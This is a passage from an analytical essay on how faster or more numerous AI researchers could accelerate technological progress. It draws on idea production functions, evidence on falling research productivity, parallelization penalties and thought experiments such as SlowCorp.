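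Temporary sources of growth can still last a long time. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, the only source that can continue indefinitely in his model. He attributes the rest to changes that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling, less discrimination in hiring and a larger share of people working in research. A large one-off gain in thinking speed could matter as much, even if its effect on growth eventually disappeared.

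### When better technology does more research

So far research effort has come from outside the equation. If AI does the research, technology itself becomes a source of effort, because better chips and software allow the same budget to run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by ε%. S is then proportional to A^ε, and the equation becomes:

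growth of A = constant × A^(λε − β)

Growth accelerates by itself if λε > β, meaning that each improvement adds more to useful research effort, after losses from duplication, than to the difficulty of finding the next one. If λε = β, technology grows at a constant rate without any increase in human effort. If λε < β, progress slows unless people keep adding effort.

Feedback that is too weak to cause acceleration can still raise the growth rate permanently. When human effort grows at rate n, the steady growth rate becomes λn/(β − λε). With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and ε = 1, the feedback raises growth from 1.3% to about 1.9% a year. The increase gets larger as λε approaches β, and when the two are equal the formula no longer gives a steady rate.

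In this notation, Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter chip generations has λ and ε equal to 1 and β equal to 0. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, β is 1, which is on the boundary.

The condition is much easier to meet in some fields than in others. With a β of 3.1 for the whole economy, each doubling of technology would have to produce 8.6 times as much effective research effort, compared with about 15% more for chip density, where the estimated β is 0.2. A self-sustaining acceleration is therefore more plausible in computing than in technology as a whole, although progress in computing could then add to research effort in other fields.

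Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's model to AI research in this way. They add up the strength of all the routes by which better algorithms help produce further improvements. Progress accelerates only if making algorithms 1% better raises the absolute improvement per year by more than 1%. In the notation used here, that is 1 − β + λε > 1, the same condition as before.

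An AI that can do all the work of AI researchers may still not set off an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which the first AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, so progress speeds up briefly and then fades.

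Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point increase would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect at around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and think it has been rising. The 9% estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, so the difference between 9% and 15% is hard to interpret. The effect could also weaken if AI research runs short of data or computing power, so an acceleration that starts might not continue.

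### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to project what happens once AI systems can do about as much research-related thinking as all human researchers combined. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. A lower λ implies a lower β, because part of the historical fall in research productivity then comes from too many researchers working at once. If human research effort grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.25% a year and becomes about 3.5 times better over a century.

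Getting all of this in ten years would require growth ten times as fast. An immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort would initially produce that growth rate, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10, but effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain it. Together, the initial increase and the later growth would multiply effort by about 620 over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that effort would have to roughly double every year if it instead grew at a constant rate from the beginning.

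In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows much faster than that. They assume that the computing power used to train models stops growing and that AI does not set off an accelerating cycle of software improvement. More efficient algorithms still multiply effort by 2.5 each year, and extra computing power for running the models doubles it, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in ten years. They calculate that technology would become about 50 times better, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. In a more aggressive scenario, AI improves its own software and effort grows 25-fold a year.

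Solving the equation exactly gives slightly less favourable figures. A century of progress then takes about a 2,700-fold increase in effort if effort grows at a constant rate, and a ten-millionfold increase produces about 280 years of progress. These corrections hardly matter because a ten-millionfold increase is still far more than a century of progress requires. The result depends much more on whether AI research effort really grows fivefold a year for a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take from trends in AI rather than from the growth model.

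It also depends on thinking being the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it isn't, and their calculations include a version in which effort combines thinking, C, with physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^α P^(1−α)

They set α, the share of thinking, at 0.7 because wages make up around 70% of US research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, a tenfold increase in thinking raises research effort only fivefold. This would shorten the eventual lead in the earlier example of a one-off jump from 57 years to 40.

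The same share weakens the projection but doesn't overturn it. Starting growth at ten times the old rate now takes an 80-fold increase in thinking instead of a 21.5-fold one. Under the conservative scenario, with no growth in physical inputs, the decade brings about 170 years of progress instead of 280. In their main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by requiring ten times more thinking than the simple model does. Their own value of 0.7 implies a factor of about thirty instead, but the total is still far below ten million.

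They also argue that AI could choose experiments better, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Since overall progress is an average across fields, rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset slower ones in medicine. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

A share of 0.7 still understates physical limits, because the formula lets enough extra thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. Research effort can therefore grow without limit even if nobody builds another laboratory. The wage share reflects how research budgets are divided today, when a laboratory can't buy ten million times as much thinking, so it is weak evidence of what the last few tenfold increases in thinking would achieve.

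MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In this model, researchers do the easily divided work first and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-millionfold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say the case for a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear. Because effort grows exponentially, the growth rate rises linearly over the decade and averages about 10.5%, which adds up to roughly 70 years of progress. The total would be lower if ideas also got harder to find, which this model leaves out.

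It is hard to choose between these versions using the historical record. US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while the projection requires it to rise by a factor of thousands or millions within ten years. Bloom and colleagues also note that λ may be lower for a sudden increase than for a gradual one, because duplication is worse when research expands quickly. A projection that takes λ from decades of slow growth may therefore overstate what a very rapid expansion of AI research would achieve.

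## What the record of research productivity shows

Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find come mostly from Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with its results in the US economy as a whole and in chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. They found research productivity falling almost everywhere. Critics dispute what the decline means, and its interpretation affects how much progress to expect from faster thinking.

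### Effort and results since the 1930s

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues count spending on research and development, plus the cost of creating software, books, music and films. They divide this total by graduates' wages, which gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They measure the results of research by the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade.

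Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from the extra effort, since growth slowed by less than half. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so effort would have had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

| Field | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
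| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer deaths avoided | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
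| Heart disease deaths avoided | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |

In the best-known case, the chip industry, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues estimate that by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The factor depends on whose research they include. It falls to 8 if they count each firm's spending only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 if they use a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, mainly because Intel was a tiny company in 1971.

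Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, although chips have a much lower β. Each 1% improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder, but chips improved very quickly. Their density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while growth was only 1.5%, which gives a β above 3.

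The crop figures in the table cover research on better seeds. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the declines are smaller, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count the years of life saved per published clinical trial. For cancer, this number fell from more than 8 years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. But it had risen in the decade before, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder. The number of trials may also overstate research effort. When all cancer publications are counted instead, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold.

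The company figures are the weakest evidence, because sales depend on much besides research. Young firms also tend to grow fast and then slow down, which would look like falling research productivity even if their researchers were as productive as ever.

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period. This history fits two assumptions about ideas equally well. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

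Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of research productivity changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues use added years for life expectancy, on the grounds that it rises in a straight line, but they use percentage growth for crop yields, which also rose in a straight line.

Percentages are still a reasonable way to judge whether growth can continue. Adding the same few thousand transistors every year to chips that already hold billions would hardly count as progress. But measurements of percentage growth don't show that researchers today have fewer or worse ideas than researchers had two generations ago.

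Another objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of technology. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Free products can reduce it, as when Wikipedia replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy. Guzey and colleagues conclude that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation, and that nobody really knows whether ideas are getting harder to find.

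They are right that it is a poor guide to a single decade or country, but the gap over seventy years is too large to explain this way, even allowing for the value of free websites. With constant research productivity, 23 times the effort should have brought 23 times the growth, or around 35% a year if growth started near its average of 1.5%. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, quotes a similar calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander. He assumed growth of 50% a year, at which somebody who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018.

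Guzey and colleagues also list four adjustments that would turn the 18-fold increase in chip researchers into a halving. One assumes that researchers' output fell fourfold because the most talented people moved into software. But Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling stayed constant.

*Draft for comment* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation, because growing effort can offset the difficulty, as it roughly did in the twentieth century.

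### Patents rise while growth does not

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from growth, so anything that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. For example, if farmers don't buy an improved seed, yields stagnate however good the research was (Asterisk, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*). *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the step from research spending to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. It matches US patents to census records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021.

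Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They fell among companies listed on the stock market, which helps to explain why earlier studies of listed companies reached more pessimistic conclusions. Patents that later inventors cited also rose per dollar, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the 2010s.

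The link from patents to growth didn't weaken either. In the first years of the data, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that firms' own patents, size and age don't explain did decline from the 1990s onwards.

Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may spread less from one firm to another than they used to. An Asterisk article about an earlier draft of their work attributes the problem to markets in which more productive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones. The patent data show that something common to many firms got worse but don't identify it, so they don't directly support either explanation.

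These results contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. New ideas per year are the growth rate of A multiplied by A, so with λ = 1 the idea production function gives:

new ideas per unit of effort = θ A^(1−β)

If β is 1, each researcher produces ideas at a constant rate, but each idea adds a smaller percentage to the growing stock. Percentage growth can therefore get harder while output per researcher stays steady. This can be true even with a β of 3 for productivity. If 1% more ideas raise productivity by only a third of a percent, a β of 1 measured in ideas becomes a β of 3 measured in productivity.

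Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the stock of patents need not grow faster when more spending produces more patents, but they report that it did over the period, which counts against a steady decline. But research spending nearly tripled over those years, so the same percentage growth may have taken more spending than before. Patent counts also leave out ideas that firms keep secret or never try to protect.

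The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause, a large number of AI researchers is what growth needs. If the obstacle is instead how ideas spread and firms compete, faster research would produce more inventions without a matching rise in income. Faster thinking would then help mainly where it also made ideas easier to adopt, for example by helping a small firm understand and copy a better production method. The evidence doesn't settle how much each cause contributes.

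### The burden of knowledge

One reason for falling research productivity is directly connected to the speed of brains. New researchers start out knowing almost nothing about their field, and the more their predecessors discovered, the more they have to learn. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the observation that a person "absorbs information at a limited rate". Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues.

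He looked for both responses in US patents. Patents don't record inventors' ages, so he used a public website to find the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next.

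He uses the microprocessor as an example of what narrow expertise leads to. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

To compare fields, Jones counted the earlier patents behind each invention, including those its predecessors cited. Inventions with more earlier patents behind them came from larger teams and more specialised people but, surprisingly, not from older ones. The average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that people consider the rewards when choosing a field, so no field can demand much longer training than the others. In his account, people in fields with more to learn master a smaller part of the field.

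The age sample isn't random, and teams could have grown for other reasons, such as more complicated equipment. Still, team size rose in all 36 technical categories and in every type of organisation, so a few unusual industries are unlikely to explain the increase.

Longer training also seems to take up some of a researcher's most productive years. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Benjamin Jones reports that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors are much less productive when young than their predecessors were a century ago, and that they don't make up for it after middle age.

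An inventor who studies from 19 to 29 and then works until 65 has 36 years of research. If she learned ten times faster, she would start at 20 and have 45 years, a quarter more. She might benefit more from breadth, since she could master several specialities and need fewer collaborators. However, some of her training is laboratory practice, which faster reading wouldn't shorten.

Breadth can be added to the idea production function. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology narrows a researcher's expertise by m%, and each 1% of narrowing reduces her output by k%. Then

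β = β₀ + km,

where β₀ is the difficulty that would remain if expertise never narrowed. With m = 0.5 and k = 1, chosen only for illustration, the burden of knowledge accounts for 0.5 of a total β of 3.1. Without it, effort growing at 4% a year would sustain growth of 1.5% instead of 1.3%.

As with thinking speed, a one-time tenfold increase in learning speed would raise growth only temporarily. To remove the extra term, learning speed would have to keep rising with the amount to be learned.

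Another advantage of AI models is that they can be copied. Benjamin Jones notes that people can pass on machines but not what they have learned, so each generation has to learn it again. Once a model has learned a field, each copy starts with that knowledge.

### Late inventions and simultaneous discoveries

Some inventions seem to have arrived long after they became possible. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let a weaver send the thread across a wide loom by pulling a cord. Weavers had already had the necessary materials and scientific knowledge for centuries. Wheeled suitcases became common only in the late twentieth century, although wheels and suitcases were old. If an invention was possible for centuries before anyone made it, perhaps too few people were thinking about the problem, and more thinking of any kind would have produced it sooner.

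Inventions can arrive late for reasons other than scarce attention. Travellers who could hire a porter had little need for wheeled luggage, and airports with long, smooth floors came late. An earlier inventor may also have had the idea and found no buyers. A late invention is evidence of scarce attention only if it was possible, wanted and affordable earlier, and historians can rarely establish all three.

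Simultaneous discoveries suggest the opposite. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Without Bell, the telephone would probably not have come much later. It depended on earlier work on electricity and telegraphs, and once that work existed, enough people were able to take the next step.

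The patent record shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Fort and colleagues found that breakthrough patents surged in the late 1980s and 1990s, as personal computers and the internet spread, and then dropped sharply. This probably happened because a new technology opened up many ideas at once and inventors then used up the easier ones, not because inventors thought faster for a decade.

Simultaneous discoveries don't prove that thinkers were plentiful. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoverers to people picking apples at random. If a thousand people each choose one of a thousand apples, about 368 apples will be chosen by exactly one person, 264 by two or more, and 368 by no one. A world with many duplicated discoveries can therefore miss more than a third of what is within reach. With two thousand pickers, only about 135 apples would remain. Doubling the number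 of pickers would yield 37% more apples and much more duplication.

The same amount of attention, spread unevenly, can thus produce both late inventions and simultaneous discoveries. Several people work on each popular problem, while nobody works on the others. Faster thinking would help most with neglected problems, provided someone directed it at them. When an idea depends on a chain of missing theorems, a fast thinker could work through them sooner, but when it depends on a missing material, thinking alone couldn't produce it.

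### What a constant brain speed can explain

Human brains have worked at about the same speed throughout recorded history, while the pace of progress has changed enormously. *Draft for comment* reproduces a calculation by Paul Romer that illustrates this. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years, income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent. Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must once have been much slower.

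Brain speed didn't change, so it can't explain the acceleration, and it can't by itself explain why research productivity later fell. The causes must include things that did change, such as the number of researchers, their tools and institutions, and the amount already known.

But a constant factor can still limit progress. A wheat field receives about as much sunlight now as it did in 1960, so sunlight doesn't explain why yields have doubled. Yet wheat still grows poorly in the shade, and adding lamps to a greenhouse can often produce a bigger crop. Similarly, brain speed could have slowed progress in every century without causing any of the changes in its pace.

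A fixed learning speed can also hold researchers back more as their field grows. It delayed researchers little when a field filled a few books, but it delays them more now that there is more to learn. If Benjamin Jones is right, the slowness of human learning is part of the reason research productivity fell, even though learning got no slower.

The historical record contains no period in which people thought twice as fast, so it provides no direct measure of the effect of speed. The main things that varied were the number of researchers and their funding. Using this record to predict the effect of faster minds requires assuming that one researcher working at double speed achieves about as much as two at normal speed.

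## Faster minds compared with more minds

A researcher who thinks thirty times faster than her colleagues could do the thinking of thirty of them in the same time by switching between their tasks. But thirty colleagues couldn't match her speed on a problem where each step depends on the result of the one before, because only one of them could work at a time.

She also wastes less effort because she remembers what she has already tried, whereas thirty people working separately may all try the same thing. In Price's comparison, a thousand people picking apples at random missed more than a third of them, while one picker working a thousand times as fast would collect them all. People can reduce duplication by talking to one another, but that takes time too, and a team of thirty has 435 pairs of people who might need to talk.

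Unlike one faster mind, thirty people know different things, make different mistakes, and can run thirty experiments by hand at once. Speed is therefore more useful than numbers mainly when the work consists of thinking and doesn't need a fresh point of view.

### The critical path

The critical path of a task is its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra workers can take over steps outside the chain, but the task still takes at least as long as one worker would need to complete the chain. Suppose a task has W steps, D of which form the critical path. If each step takes a second, H workers need at least W/H seconds or D seconds, whichever is longer. One worker who is s times as fast needs W/s seconds, however long the critical path is.

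Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but the critical path can be as short as ten additions, because people can add the numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on. At one addition per second, one person working alone needs 17 minutes. Thirty people who each total about 34 numbers and then combine their results need about 39 seconds. One person who is thirty times as fast needs 34 seconds, so for this task the extra speed helps about as much as the extra people.

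Predicting the paths of three stars that attract one another is much harder to divide. In general, no practical formula gives their positions at a distant date, so an astronomer calculates them in small steps, each starting from the positions at the end of the last. Suppose the prediction takes a million steps and one person needs a second for each, or nearly 12 days in all. A step involves three pairs of stars, so three people could share it and perhaps finish in four days, but most of the other 27 people in a team of thirty would have nothing to do. One person working thirty times as fast would finish in just over nine hours.

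Research includes work that can be divided among many minds, such as testing ten thousand compounds against the same bacterium, and work whose steps depend on earlier ones, such as a proof in which each partial result suggests what to try next.

### Inherently serial problems

A long critical path sometimes comes from the method rather than the problem. Adding 1,024 numbers from left to right takes 1,023 sequential steps, but adding them in pairs, and then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, takes only ten steps if all the additions in each step happen at once. Some problems may have no such shortcut.

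Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, define this idea exactly. They call a problem with input size N parallel if it can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of N. They call every other problem inherently serial. Adding a list of numbers is parallel, since doubling the length of the list adds only one step.

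They hypothesize that predicting moving bodies, making long sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. For moving bodies, they rely on a 1982 construction in which billiard balls, bouncing off walls and one another, can carry out any computation. A general shortcut for predicting the balls would therefore be a shortcut for every computation. The construction uses many carefully placed balls, so it doesn't show whether predicting the motion of three stars is inherently serial.

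Liu and colleagues assume, without proving it, that some problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. Most computer scientists share this assumption, and the claim depends on it. The claim also concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A difficult Sudoku may require a long chain of deductions, while an easy one lets the solver fill in many squares independently. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer, which is often all a scientist needs.

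Liu and colleagues also cite tests of language models on mathematics problems. With the same total number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning gave better results than a majority vote over many shorter attempts. This result is expected if the problems have long critical paths, although a majority vote is also a crude way to combine several people's work.

### Headcount and speed in the equations

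The usual idea production function doesn't distinguish faster researchers from more researchers. Both increase research effort S, and λ reduces the benefit of both. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, separate the two when they estimate how much AI could speed up AI research. If H is the number of researchers and s is their speed, the amount of useful thinking is

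C = s H^λ

The exponent applies only to headcount because faster researchers don't get in each other's way more than before. Thinking then combines with the computing power available for experiments, K:

growth of A = θ C^α K^(1−α) A^(−β)

Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, and keep computing power fixed.

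| Change | Calculation | Initial speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many researchers | 30^(0.6 × 0.5) | 2.8 times |
| 30 times the thinking speed | 30^0.5 | 5.5 times |
| Both | 2.8 × 5.5 | about 15 times |

Both gains are far below thirtyfold, mostly because computing power doesn't grow. If α were 1, progress would be 7.7 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 30 times as fast with researchers working at 30 times the speed. To match that increase in speed by hiring, the company would need 30^(1/0.6), or about 290, times as many researchers.

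This also changes how far a one-off gain in thinking speed puts technology ahead in the long run. In the earlier example, where λ affected speed and headcount equally, a tenfold gain produced a lead of about 57 years. If λ affects only headcount, the lead becomes (ln s)/(λn), which is 77 years with λ at 0.75. The lead is longer because a growing workforce loses part of its effort to duplication and so takes longer to match the gain in speed.

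### Estimates of the parallelization penalty

There is little evidence to determine λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, puts it at about 0.55 for changes close to the present size of AI companies, and considers 0.4 plausible. Others have suggested values as low as 0.2. The implications for a company with 1,000 researchers differ greatly across these values.

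| λ | Speed one researcher needs to match 1,000 | Speed 100 researchers need to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times normal | 1.6 times normal |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.55 | 45 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 5.6 times |

Greenblatt finds it implausible that one average OpenAI researcher at 16 times normal speed could do as much as 1,000 at normal speed, but he thinks it reasonable that 100 at 2.5 times normal speed could. A λ of 0.4 implies both, so λ probably varies with the number of researchers. Two people can usually divide a project without much loss, but the thousandth person has more trouble finding useful work that nobody else is doing.

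Some of the disagreement may only be about how λ is defined. In Davidson and Houlden's example, progress rises with headcount to the power 0.3, which is λ multiplied by α. Anyone who estimated the effect of hiring with computing power held fixed would get 0.3, and might report it as λ.

Estimates of the penalty from human research may also be too high for AI. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and employers hire less able people, so extra spending buys less research even if nobody duplicates work. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows.

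### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much a company would lose if its researchers thought more slowly, because no company has ever had researchers who think fifty times faster than people do. They compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of time to use it. A shorter deadline represents slower thinking, since a researcher who thinks fifty times more slowly does about a week's worth of thinking in a year.

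| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mixture at such a company | Close to the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing power in total | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

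Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain what is special about the speed of human brains. Aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than humans could run the same thought experiment, and they would be wrong to conclude that human speed would bring them little benefit.

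Headcount falls fivefold from NormalCorp to SlowCorp but rises fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse in larger groups. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger, each change has an effect of a little over a factor of three. If α is 0.5, Davidson and Houlden's equation then gives a speed-up of between 12 and 13 times for either step, before accounting for differences in ability.

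Greenblatt and Lifland themselves consider whether a shortage of researchers might hurt NormalCorp more than a surplus would help, since it may already have about the right balance of researchers and chips. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses 99% of her water loses most of her crop, but a hundred times more water hardly helps if her land stays the same. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this asymmetry matters much, because computing power in AI research grew more than ten-millionfold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful throughout. A commenter replied that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest models, and that the number of those experiments has not grown with computing power.

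Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and no one knows how to use so many. Today's methods developed alongside today's ratio of researchers to chips. If researchers had always been that scarce, companies would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp in that world, but nobody can say by how much. This objection undermines the tenfold figure more than the general argument, because it gives no reason to think that research couldn't benefit from minds faster than today's humans.

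Other replies questioned the gain from AutomatedCorp. One commenter preferred a tenfold speed-up to a twentyfold one because a thousand research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights fifty times over. The post's author replied that even with a λ of 0.4, fifty times as many workers would be worth about as much as a fivefold gain in speed, and AutomatedCorp's workers are also fifty times faster. He described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of and thought it came from studies of software engineering. Another reply doubted the value of speed itself, arguing that thinking longer between experiments brings sharply diminishing returns and that researchers learn to choose good experiments mostly by running them.

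### A ceiling on parallel effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. Even a low value of λ implies that it can. At 0.4, a company could double its useful thinking by employing 5.7 times as many people, and could keep doubling it the same way. Trammell's counterexample is a team of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

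Trammell concludes that the amount of research effort anyone can use at one time has a ceiling. He calls what sets it "parallelization technology", which includes every tool and method that helps people to divide work, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulation of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes side by side. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. In his model,

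usable research effort = the smaller of (research effort, parallelization technology)

Adding researchers speeds up progress only until their effort reaches the ceiling. Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did. If so, historical growth provides little evidence about what happens when AI multiplies the number of researchers very quickly.

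His question is what the ceiling does to an intelligence explosion in which better AI produces more AI researchers:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the ordinary growth model still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

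The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration was λε > β, where ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%. Suppose the same improvement raises the ceiling by μ%. Once research effort reaches the ceiling, extra effort no longer matters, and the condition becomes λμ > β. Economists have estimated β but have hardly any evidence about μ.

Trammell sees the time that experiments take as a bottleneck in AI research, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips would shorten each one. A company can't avoid the wait by trying every possibility at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

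The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems may do this much better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain. Copies of today's models also tend to make the same mistakes. For a similar reason, he suggests, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

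Faster thinking largely avoids the coordination problem, because a single mind can do more work without dividing it. But it doesn't shorten a training run unless the chips that run the experiments also get faster.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Because every group would have the same deadline, the results would distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over a long period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the ceiling.

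### Tests with growing teams of AI agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test on different problems. Up to 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, had 12 hours to work on each of 12 tasks, which included speeding up code for AI chips and writing computer-checkable proofs. An automatic scorer rated every attempt, and only the best one counted.

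Agents that worked independently soon stopped adding much. Twenty of them achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Statistics offers a simple explanation. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, the best of H independent attempts is expected to score about

m + d√(2 ln H)

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 would raise the best score by only about 1.3 standard deviations, which is slower growth than any fixed λ above zero would give.

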